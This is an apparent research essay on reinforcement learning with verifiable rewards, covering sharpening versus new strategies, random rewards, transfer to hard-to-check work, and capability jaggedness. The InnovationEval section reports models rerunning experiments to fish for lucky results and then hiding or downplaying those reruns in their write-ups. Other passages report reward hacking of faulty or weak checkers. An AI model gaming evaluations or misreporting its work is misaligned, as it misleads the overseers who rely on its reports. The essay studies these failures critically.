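On one set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL's accuracy on a single attempt was 96%, compared with 12% for its starting model. With 2,048 attempts, both models solved every puzzle. Training therefore added nothing as measured by pass@2048, but a user would reasonably say that the model had learned to colour graphs.

Capability profiles normally describe what a system does in one attempt or a few, so RLVR can create a peak in a model's profile without giving it any solution that the base model could not have produced. The evidence of sharpening supports the third view about where abilities come from, but the reward still has a large influence on which abilities become reliable.

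The value of a high pass@k also depends on the task. Automatic tests can find the one correct program among a base model's 256 attempts, but a user has no comparable way to pick out one excellent business strategy among 256. On hard-to-check tasks, a rare success is of little use until it becomes common, and RLVR cannot directly make it so.

### Solutions that the base model does not reach

GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome this by adding a few worked solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on the teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then applied GRPO to a wider set. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, average pass@256 rose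 by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. A small number of examples can thus extend the range of problems a model can solve, but the new ideas came at least partly from the teacher.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, tested whether RLVR could produce new strategies without a teacher. They built an artificial language in which a letter can expand into a longer string and a string can contract back into a letter. They trained a small network from scratch on chains of single steps, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. They then used GRPO to reward it for reducing a long string to the correct letter, whether or not the intermediate steps followed the rules.

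The network could write only 256 tokens per attempt. On harder problems, the ordinary sequence of steps exceeded that limit, so the network had to find shortcuts. For example, if the rules allow *ae* to become *c* and *bc* to become *a*, a shortcut turns *bae* directly into *a*. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained network solved 17.5% of 80 test problems and none of the 32 in the two hardest groups. After GRPO, it could solve problems from those groups within 16 attempts. Shortcuts became common only after about 5,000 training steps and became more common than single steps at around 12,500, so a shorter experiment would not have shown the change.

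Failed attempts helped GRPO keep valid shortcuts and discard invalid ones. Suppose that four of eight attempts succeed, and that an invalid shortcut appears in one success and three failures. A method that copies successful attempts would copy the shortcut. GRPO raises the shortcut's probability once and lowers it three times, so it becomes rarer. In the experiment, a copying method called rejection fine-tuning improved faster than GRPO at first but levelled off, and produced many more invalid shortcuts.

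Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test by having Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, simplify logic circuits. After an introduction to the basic steps, the model rarely solved the problems that required shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, it solved 57 of 160 such problems in 16 attempts each. Training had never required one particular shortcut, but the model correctly applied it on seven of the nine circuits where it was useful.

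This is good evidence that RLVR can build strategies that the starting model almost never produces. But the strategies compressed steps the model already knew, and the problems were hard mainly because output was limited. RLVR also needed the right pretraining data. When the artificial language's contractions rarely followed one another there, the network never reliably learned shortcuts, even if contractions were just as frequent overall.

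*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings with the crossing curves. It studies agents in a simple simulated world that have to learn to change course after a failure. Whether GRPO discovered this new behaviour or only sharpened old habits depended on how many groups of attempts were likely to contain a success with it. For example, if a new strategy succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, about one group of eight in 1,250 contains a success. A run of 1,000 groups would probably include none or one, but a run of 100,000 would include about 80. The same algorithm could therefore sharpen old habits in a short run but discover the new strategy in a long one. The paper covers only one kind of behaviour, and its formula failed for settings outside the range it was fitted to.

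Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that success depends on whether the base model is already likely enough to produce the desired behaviour. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on partly pretrained models raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school word problems, and a base model's pass@k predicted how well it would do after reinforcement learning. The base model might still overtake the trained one with more than 32 attempts, since in Yue and colleagues' measurements this sometimes took hundreds.

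### Random and wrong rewards

If RLVR mainly brings out existing abilities, even a poor reward might sometimes improve a model's performance. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained about 21 percentage points on a mathematics benchmark when trained with random rewards, about 24 when rewarded for wrong answers, and about 29 when rewarded for correct ones. Other model families, including Llama, gained little or got worse with the random and wrong-answer rewards. The Qwen model often wrote out its reasoning as program code and was more accurate when it did. Training with random rewards made it write code more often.

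Researchers have disputed the cause. Shao and colleagues suggested that GRPO's clipping rule favours whatever the model already tends to do. Others argued that the benchmark problems had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data, or that a fairly accurate model produces few wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested these explanations on OLMo-2, a seven-billion-weight model whose developers have published versions from throughout its training. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, so leaked answers could not fully explain any gains. The effect of the rewards depended on how far the model's earlier training had progressed:

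| Version of OLMo-2 | Accuracy before RLVR | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (34 billion tokens) | Not stated | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of main pretraining (3.9 trillion tokens) | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Just after a switch to more selected data | 13.5% | Large | 26.8 points |

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so any ability they bring out must come from the model and the wording of the problems. In one experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

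The model's starting accuracy did not fully explain the gains either. Mao and colleagues trained two versions of OLMo-2 on the same attempts with the same random rewards. The version from just after the switch in data gained 13.7 points on average, and the slightly earlier one gained 2.9.

Training with random rewards is unreliable. Only four of eight runs produced the large gains in the last row of the table. Across 12 versions from the later stage, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points on average.

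The middle row also limits what we can conclude from the random-reward results. At the end of main pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by about 75 points more than random ones, so it mattered a great deal whether the rewards tracked correctness. An improvement after RLVR is therefore weak evidence of a new ability unless researchers also test the same model with random rewards or a better prompt. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites one such comparison, in which starting Qwen3's answers with a short cue such as "Alright" recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning.

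### Larger models and longer training

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 40 billion weights and a few hundred training steps. In the largest published test, *Ring-Zero* (2026), Tang, Cao and colleagues applied RLVR to a base model with a trillion weights, without giving it any worked solutions by people. After the first stage of training, the model scored 84.2% on the 2026 AIME, compared with 65.3% for a model with 104 billion weights trained the same way. Later stages, which included training on shortened versions of the larger model's own solutions, raised its score to 93.2%.

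Tang and colleagues report that training had two phases. In an initial "discovery" phase, the model became able to solve a wider range of problems. In a longer "sharpening" phase, it became more reliable within that range. They describe discovery as unlocking dormant pathways, which is closer to bringing out abilities than to creating them. A large base model may have more rare successes for RLVR to reinforce, which would explain why discovery is easier to see at this scale. However, the evidence comes from one family of models on mathematics.

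Results from smaller models suggest the opposite. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-weight model through 300 steps of RLVR, and its pass@256 on olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. That drop is weak evidence because it equals one problem in a set of 30.

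The small-model results are therefore still good evidence that ordinary RLVR can reduce the variety of solutions, but they do not establish a limit on what larger models or longer runs can achieve. A direct test would measure pass@k throughout the training of several very large models, on problems outside the training set.

### Research-level mathematics

By late 2026, AI had helped to produce results that no earlier human text contained, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude. These results don't prove that reinforcement learning gave the models new abilities. Nobody expects a base model to write such a proof in a few hundred attempts, but a system that can check its work along the way can turn rare successes into reliable progress.

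Suppose a proof needs 100 steps and a model gets each one right 1% of the time. Its chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one attempt is 1 in 10²⁰⁰. If a proof-checker can confirm each step separately, the model can make up to 1,000 attempts at a step before moving on. It then completes the proof 99.6% of the time, with at most 100,000 attempts in total. The system can therefore prove far more without any change to the model.

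The calculation assumes that someone has divided the proof into the right steps. A proof-checker such as Lean can confirm that an intermediate claim is true, but not that it will help prove the theorem. Choosing useful claims is the harder part of research, and RLVR may have improved models at it. Agents that work with a proof-checker also receive feedback during an attempt, unlike the models in most pass@k experiments. Yue and colleagues suggested that such interaction might let reinforcement learning go beyond the base model.

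Anthropic and OpenAI have published little about how they trained the models behind the results of 2026. Outsiders do not know how much of the training was RLVR, which mathematics it included, or how well the base models perform when given many attempts. The companies could separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of search by running a base model in the same system as the trained model, with the same proof-checker and amount of computation. If the base model found comparable proofs, search and pretraining would explain most of the results.

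## Do gains on checkable tasks carry over to tasks that are hard to check?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes models better at the tasks it rewards. If part of that improvement carries over to tasks that can't be checked automatically, a narrow objective can still produce broad ability. Researchers have measured transfer directly in small models, but mostly from one checkable task to another. The leading models have improved at work that is much harder to check, but their developers disclose too little about the training to show where the improvement came from.

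### Transfer between checkable domains

Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *To Mix or To Merge*, trained copies of a model with four billion weights on five kinds of task. These were mathematics, programming, science questions, instruction following (such as keeping to a required format) and agent tasks, in which a model uses software tools over several turns. The model had already learned from about 14 million worked examples, and each copy then received 400 steps of GRPO on one kind of task. The table gives the change in percentage points on one benchmark of each kind:

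| Trained on | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Instructions | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +21.6 | +3.7 | +15.8 | +1.7 | +0.3 |
| Programming | +5.6 | +9.1 | +3.9 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Science | +8.7 | +1.7 | +11.1 | +1.7 | −0.5 |
| Instructions | +11.8 | +4.9 | +6.9 | +21.1 | +0.5 |
| Agent tasks | +1.6 | +7.0 | +3.4 | +2.4 | +9.1 |

Training on one domain did almost no harm to scores in the others. Mathematics training raised the science score more than science training did, perhaps because the science questions depend more on reasoning and calculation than on scientific knowledge. The agent score, by contrast, rose by nine points after agent training but changed by less than one point after any other kind. Agent training also raised the programming score by seven points, so transfer between two skills can be strong in one direction and absent in the other.

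Training on instruction following raised the mathematics score by almost 12 points, although it probably taught the model no mathematics. Rewarding almost any kind of careful answer may lead a model to reason for longer or make fewer mistakes. That would fit the earlier finding that even random rewards sometimes bring out mathematical ability. A control run with random rewards would show how much of the transfer in the table comes from this general effect.

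Wang and colleagues also trained a model on all five kinds of task together, and its agent score rose by 10.7 points, slightly more than the specialist's. If the tasks were mixed in proportion to the sizes of their data sets, this model practised on about 15,000 agent problems, counting repeats, and the specialist on about 51,000. Training on the other tasks may therefore have reduced the agent practice the model needed, as one would expect if general ability develops under either process. But the specialist may have stopped improving early, in which case its extra practice made no difference.

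All five kinds of task can be checked automatically, so the experiment does not test whether gains carry over to work that is hard to check. Still, the agent tasks most resemble office work, and they gained least from training on the other kinds.

### Answers that are harder to check

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, came closer to varying only checkability. They generated graduate-level problems on the same topics with three kinds of answer: a multiple-choice option, a number, or a mathematical object such as an equation or a matrix. A simple program can compare two numbers, but equations are harder to compare because the same equation can be written in many ways. In one case a standard program rejected a correct answer because it contained the product "in" where the reference had "ni".

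They then trained copies of another four-billion-weight model on each version and tested every copy on all three kinds of answer:

| Answers in training | Mathematical objects (PrincipiaBench) | Multiple choice (GPQA-Diamond) | Numbers (AIME 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.3% | 18.1% | 10.2% |
| Multiple choice | 25.0% | 29.3% | 19.8% |
| Numbers | 27.3% | 43.5% | 23.8% |
| Mathematical objects | 29.7% | 43.6% | 24.0% |

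Training on numerical problems raised the model's score on mathematical-object problems by 16 points, compared with 18 points from training on those problems directly. This is good evidence that a skill can transfer from answers that are easy to check to harder ones. But each of these problems still has one correct answer that a good enough checker can recognise, unlike the problem of choosing a business strategy.

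Training on multiple-choice questions, whose answers are the easiest to check, was the least effective, even for multiple-choice tests. A model can sometimes earn the reward by guessing or working backwards from the options instead of solving the problem. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from a set of mathematics and engineering questions, OpenAI's o3 scored 63%, down from 69%.

The quality of the checker mattered a great deal when the answers were mathematical objects. With a large language model as the checker, the trained model's average score across all the benchmarks rose from 13.3% to 31.8%. With a rule-based program, it rose to only 16.3%. With a small model built specially for checking answers, it fell to 9.5%, and the score on the 2024 AIME fell from 12.5% to 0.4%. Yet this small checker agreed with people on 83% of a set of disputed answers, compared with 95% for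 the large one. The trained model may have learned to write answers that the small checker wrongly accepted, though the experiment does not establish this. On problems with simpler, mostly numerical answers, all three checkers gave similar results.

### Rubrics, model judges and human demonstrations

Developers are extending rewards to work with no single correct answer, and in each method some imperfect measure takes the place of correctness.

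A rubric is a list of criteria, and a grader, usually a language model, decides which of them an answer meets. The score measures whether the answer contains what the rubric's author thought to list. Suppose a rubric for contract reviews awards one point for each of ten risks the review names. A review that names all ten and also invents a law gets full marks, as does one that includes the ten in a list of 40 possible risks without saying which matter. Extra criteria can penalise both faults, but only after someone has thought of those faults.

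A model judge can compare whole answers without a fixed list. Aggarwal and colleagues used RLVR to train a judge to reason about which answers are better, then used its rankings to reward another model. They report that this worked better than rule-based checks in mathematics and physics, and that it also worked for instruction following that no rule could score. A judge trained on answers from the model it would later reward worked better than a larger judge without that training.

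This method scores answers by the judge's preferences, so a model can earn reward with whatever the judge overrates, such as confidence or length. If the judge learned to evaluate answers mainly on problems with known solutions, the method also depends on that skill carrying over to problems without them.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combined an automatic check with examples of human work. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell people's answers from the model's. An answer that fails the check earns nothing, and one that passes earns the discriminator's estimate of the chance that a person wrote it. For an ideal discriminator that sees equal numbers of both, this chance is

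$$D=\frac{h}{h+m}$$

where *h* is how often people give that kind of answer and *m* is how often the model does. Suppose that people fix a bug by rewriting the whole function 10% of the time and the model does so 90% of the time. A correct rewrite then earns 0.1 and a correct small edit earns 0.9, so the model shifts towards small edits. Once it rewrites functions as often as people do, both kinds of fix earn 0.5 and the pressure disappears.

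In the experiment, this method raised a model's accuracy at fixing bugs from 50% to 65% and kept its changes about as small as people's. A model trained with ordinary RLVR reached similar accuracy but learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions in the prompt not to. A model trained with only the discriminator made small edits but was no more accurate than before training.

Damani and colleagues also applied the method to short stories, replacing the automatic check with a language model's verdict. A judge preferred the model's story to a popular human one in 22% of comparisons, up from 2%, where 50% would mean parity. The stories were also more varied than those from a model trained on the judge's verdict alone. Another test used number puzzles with a deliberately faulty checker. The model trained with RLVR learned to exploit the fault, while the combined reward raised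 actual accuracy from 20% to 60%.

A model can fool a discriminator by copying superficial features of human writing, such as its formatting. In the story experiment, Damani and colleagues reduced this risk by showing the discriminator only a short description of each story, but this also hid the quality of individual sentences. The method also works less well when models approach or pass human level, because an excellent answer that no person would have written looks machine-made and gets a lower reward.

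All three methods can improve a model at hard-to-check work by rewarding that work directly, though imprecisely. A better score on such work is therefore not by itself evidence that gains carried over from checkable tasks.

### Judging arguments and research proposals

Philosophical argument has no answer key, so it seems a good test of whether models improve at hard-to-check work. The AI safety non-profit Redwood Research built a benchmark called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), which Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) include in a wider index of conceptual reasoning. According to Epoch AI, LMCA contains 1,461 arguments against 560 positions in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Experts have rated the arguments, and a model's score is the correlation between its ratings and theirs. Todd reports steady, rapid improvement and thinks models are only a couple of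 years behind on such tasks. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match human experts in the first half of 2028.

The benchmark makes one part of philosophy checkable by using experts' opinions as the answer key. It tests whether a model can evaluate an argument, which may be easier than inventing a good one. A model can also score higher by sharing the experts' prejudices. With 2,140 ratings in total, more than half of the arguments have only one expert's rating, so that expert's quirks can count as correct answers.

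Developers could turn the same ratings into a reward. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes fine-tuning a model to evaluate arguments of this kind and proposes using the method to build reward models. If developers adopt this method, later gains on LMCA could come from direct training.

Models do worse at judging research plans. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, this is barely distinguishable from chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that researchers agree with each other about 77% of the time. To reach that level, they had the researchers discuss their disagreements and kept only judgements held with strong confidence, so they made the task checkable partly by removing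 the cases that were hardest to check.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubts that training on one hard-to-check research benchmark would help much on others, because models would already be much stronger if such transfer were easy.

Choosing a good question may be harder for models than designing a study to answer it. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. This fits Toby Ord's observation that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature available in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their research proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but did far worse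 on the concrete approaches. A brilliant proposal that nobody else had thought of would score poorly on this test, so it measures agreement with a research community better than originality.

### Designing experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured research judgement by its results instead of by experts' opinions. They gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. The model under test designed each experiment and interpreted the outcome, while a fixed coding agent wrote and ran the programs. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor (GPU). Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and Jaffe and Sherburn kept the best human attempt at each problem for comparison.

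Their main measure is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 GPU hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among the best models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. The quality of the models' final results has doubled only about every 15 months throughout, with no clear acceleration.

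TasteVal's problems are checkable by design. Scoring an attempt usually takes less than ten minutes and involves little random error, and the model can see its score on practice data after each experiment. To test how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the practice data in four of the problems. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, chance could explain either drop, and the human experts never had to work without a score. In almost every run, the models built their own tests, which can make a task partly checkable, and Opus 5.0 was better at building them than Opus 4.5.

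The experts were still better at an important part of the work, telling real improvements from chance variation. The strongest of them began by measuring how much results varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. None of 540 solutions from models contained a component that was new to the literature, but none of the experts' solutions did either.

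TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. It is good evidence that models have improved at designing experiments when they have a clear measure of success, but much weaker evidence about research that lacks one.

### Legal work and forecasting

Legal work depends on expert judgement, but parts of it have clear requirements. Todd cites Harvey LAB, a benchmark of realistic legal tasks for AI agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could not complete any of them in March 2026, but by November GPT-6.2 could complete about 16%.

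A count of completed tasks can make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose a model must meet 20 independent requirements to complete a task. A model that meets each requirement 80% of the time completes about 1% of the tasks, and one that meets each 91% of the time completes about 15%. A list of requirements also makes it possible to train models on legal work, much as a rubric does. The benchmark scores cannot show whether GPT-6.2 improved through practice on legal tasks, practice on other tasks or better pretraining.

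Forecasting also calls for judgement, but it is easier to check than philosophy because anyone can score a forecast once the outcome is known. Developers do not need to wait for outcomes, because they can train a model on questions about events that have already happened, but after its pretraining data ends. They can generate many such questions from old news, provided that no later information leaks in. Better forecasts would therefore be weak evidence of transfer from mathematics or programming, since they could also come from direct training on forecasting or from better ways of searching for news.

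### Simulated settings and real ones

The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that progress on artificial tasks will carry over to most jobs. In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, Lee (2026) compares the problem to one in robotics. The company Figure taught a robot to walk in a simulator, and the skill worked on the real robot without changes. A floor is easy to simulate because it does not react. Hammering a nail is much harder to simulate because the simulator has to reproduce all the forces between the hand and the hammer. A robot may learn a grip that works only because of the simulator's errors.

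On this account, models excel at mathematics and programming because the training setting hardly differs from the real one. A programming language follows the same rules in both, and a proof that passes a proof-checker in training would also pass afterwards. Almost every other profession involves dealing with people, whom nobody can simulate well. Lee therefore does not expect AI to massively disrupt those professions in 2027 or 2028.

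The danger grows with the amount of training. Suppose 1,000 ways of holding a hammer each succeed half the time in reality, but the simulator misjudges each one by a random amount, typically ten percentage points. The grip that scores best in the simulator will appear to succeed about 82% of the time, but will still succeed only half the time with a real hammer. This error grows as more grips are tried. The same happens when a model tries many answers and an imperfect judge scores them.

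Lee's evidence about robots is stronger than his evidence about office work. He points out that lawyers, architects and salespeople use AI but that it has not transformed their professions. Slow adoption or unreliable models could also explain that. He expects improving models through use in real workplaces to be slower and more expensive than simulation, but companies can still do it, so his argument supports a delay better than a permanent limit.

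*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the grading criteria on average. In an earlier test, an Epoch researcher had found that AI failed every task he took from his own job. The tasks and grading differed, so the two results do not measure a rate of progress. They do show that models can now do a substantial part of some real work, although an employer may have little use for a project plan that meets two-thirds of the requirements.

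### Uneven skill in a sliding puzzle

A model can have gaps even when its training setting is identical to the real one. Aatish Bhatia's sliding-puzzle model learns by imitating written solutions, and the numbers of possible boards show how uneven such a model could be.

Suppose every training puzzle starts from a thoroughly scrambled board. About 10.5 trillion arrangements are solvable, and fewer than 4,000 of them are within ten moves of the finish. A million random puzzles would almost certainly include none of those. The network would encounter nearly finished boards only at the end of long solutions. It might then solve a badly scrambled board but fail on one that is two moves from finished.

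Half of all arrangements are unsolvable. Since the training sentences contain only solved puzzles, the network would also get no practice at recognising an unsolvable one. A developer could fix both weaknesses by adding the missing boards, because everything in the game is easy to check. Some of the unevenness in larger models may likewise come from what their training covers, even on tasks that are easy to check.

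### Rediscovering a published method

InnovationEval, a test from Epoch AI, requires more invention than TasteVal. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU hours each, without internet access, to invent a better way of training a language model after pretraining. Epoch compared the results with a recent method from human researchers, in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. Neither Fable 5 nor Sol had seen the paper that introduced this method.

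By a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. But the method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when the two were compared at equal training time. The model also seems to have copied the idea from earlier work. Fable 5 found no real improvement.

Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. This is the hammer problem again, but the models' reasoning showed they knew the reruns would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Fable 5 barely mentioned the reruns in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own.

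Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training did not match it either. Epoch's researchers concluded that coming up with an idea and carrying it out are both bottlenecks.

The target was demanding because the human method came from a successful paper, and many human projects with the same budget would also have failed to produce one. A fairer comparison would be with a group of researchers who attempted the task under the same conditions. The test also covers only one invention, and the two models that had not seen the paper were no longer the best available when Epoch published the results.

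InnovationEval's main weakness as evidence about checkability is that the models had a numerical score to measure their own progress. They still failed, so a lack of feedback cannot be the whole explanation. The project also required a long chain of decisions, and the score was noisy enough to mislead or tempt them. TasteVal's scores were quicker and less noisy, which may be one reason models did so much better there.

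### Separating transfer from direct training

Researchers can attribute an improvement to transfer only if they know what the model trained on, as they do for the small models. The gains between mathematics, programming and science are consistent with partial transfer, as is the improvement at equations after training on numerical answers. Some of the gains between domains may have come from models becoming more careful in general, which would be a limited kind of transfer.

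The improvement in agent skills is consistent with direct training, because it was noticeable only when the training included agent tasks. On the strict test of instruction following, the model likewise gained 21 points from training on instruction following and at most 2.4 from any other kind. The small, tidy bug fixes also appeared only after Damani and colleagues began rewarding similarity to human work.

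Leading models have improved at philosophical argument, law and experimental design, but either transfer from checkable tasks or direct training could explain their rising scores. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that AI companies may not yet be training models specifically to design experiments. If so, that skill has improved as a by-product of other training, but outsiders cannot confirm this. The failures in InnovationEval could likewise reflect either poor transfer or the difficulty of the project.

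A developer could distinguish between the explanations by training two copies of the same base model. One would train only on mathematics and programming, and the other would also receive rewards for evaluating philosophical arguments. Experts not involved in the training would then rate new arguments written by both copies. If the copy without philosophical training improved almost as much as the other, most of the gain would come from transfer. If it hardly improved, the model would need direct training to develop the skill.

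## Do the differences shrink as models scale?

Models can overtake people at one skill after another and still have a very different capability profile. To find out whether the differences are shrinking, researchers have to measure, over several generations of models, how unevenly the models' scores are spread relative to people's. The evidence so far, from test scores, paid work and the internal workings of neural networks, is mixed.

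### A jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose an index that reduces a model's profile to one number. They start with a z-score for each task, which is the number of standard deviations by which the model scores above or below the human average. They clip each z-score at a limit, such as 3, so that one enormous strength cannot dominate the result. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped scores:

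$$z'_i=\max\!\left(-C,\ \min\!\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right),\qquad J=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i-\bar z'\right)^2}$$

Here *x* is the model's score on task *i*, *μ* and *σ* are the human average and standard deviation, *C* is the limit, and *N* is the number of tasks. *J* is zero for a model that scores one standard deviation below the human average on every task, or one above it on every task.

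Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind illustrate the method with two versions of the company's Gemini model. The tasks are the 15 problems of the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids.

| | AIME 2025 | z-score | ARC-AGI-1 | z-score | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 0 | 64.2% (22.8) | 0 | |
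| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | +1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | +2.29 | 75% | +0.47 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, *J* is half the distance between the z-scores. It fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because the newer model improved much more at the puzzles than at mathematics.

The tests' maximum scores made a fall in *J* likely. A perfect score is 2.50 standard deviations above the human average on the AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1. Gemini 2.5 Pro could therefore gain at most 0.51 standard deviations in mathematics but up to 2.59 on the puzzles, so almost any large improvement would have lowered its *J*. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have a *J* of 0.47, whatever its other abilities.

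The human averages also describe different groups. AIME competitors have to qualify through an earlier contest, while the ARC-AGI-1 average comes from ordinary adults. Most adults would score close to zero on the AIME. If they were the baseline, both models would reach the limit of 3 in mathematics. *J* would still fall, from 2.01 for the older model to 1.26 for the newer one, but the size of the index depends on which baseline is used.

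Clipping causes a different problem once models are far ahead of people. A model that is 4 standard deviations above people at negotiation and 40 above at mathematics scores 3 on both, so its *J* is zero. Without clipping, its *J* would be 18. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest a measure based on medians instead. They present their numbers only as an example and leave measuring real profiles to later research.

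### A profile of ten abilities

A broader measurement suggests that unevenness persisted as models improved. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, scored two OpenAI models on ten abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used psychological classification of human abilities. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total, and 100% stands for the level of a well-educated adult. The table converts their results to a percentage for each ability:

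| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
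| **Average** | **27%** | **57%** |

The average more than doubled, but the ten scores did not become more even. Their standard deviation rose from 27 to 31 points, though some of that rise comes from the scale, because scores between 0 and 100 can spread most when their average is near the middle. Seven abilities improved, while long-term memory and speed did not change. The comparison covers only two models from one company, and GPT-5 is now several generations old.

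Critics object to how Hendrycks and colleagues combine the scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that, in an ordinary average, great strength in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. Its own measure penalises uneven profiles and gives GPT-5 only 24%. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) describes a hypothetical system that scores 90% on speed and zero on storing memories. Its speed would add nine points to its general intelligence score, although it could retain nothing from one session to the next.

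*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that the list of ten abilities also leaves out six that psychologists include in a fuller list of 16, among them touch, smell and physical coordination. A model could therefore score 100% without being able to control a body.

### Do benchmark scores rise together?

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, as we would expect if one general ability lay behind all their skills. Epoch AI ranked models on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two programming tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) also found strong positive correlations in scores from 39 models and 14 benchmarks between 2019 and 2025.

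Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for the weighted averages of benchmark scores that capture the most variation between models. The first accounts for about half the variation and gives every benchmark a positive weight. This resembles the general factor in human test scores, which accounts for about 40%, but the models were released over several years, and newer ones are better at nearly everything. A group of children aged 4 to 14 would also produce a strong general factor, because the older children would do better on every test.

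For example, suppose release date explains 80% of the variation in each of two benchmarks, and the remaining variation is unrelated between them. The correlation across all models would be 0.8, but it would be zero among models released at the same time. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its rankings, since some of its benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025.

Another pattern remained after Epoch AI removed the general one, though it was barely distinguishable from noise. Some models were unusually good at operating computers and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that fitted this pattern best were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the extra effort apparently did little to improve the models' mathematics.

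Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs every skill, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world. A better test would measure an unusual skill that no developer had trained for, but outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

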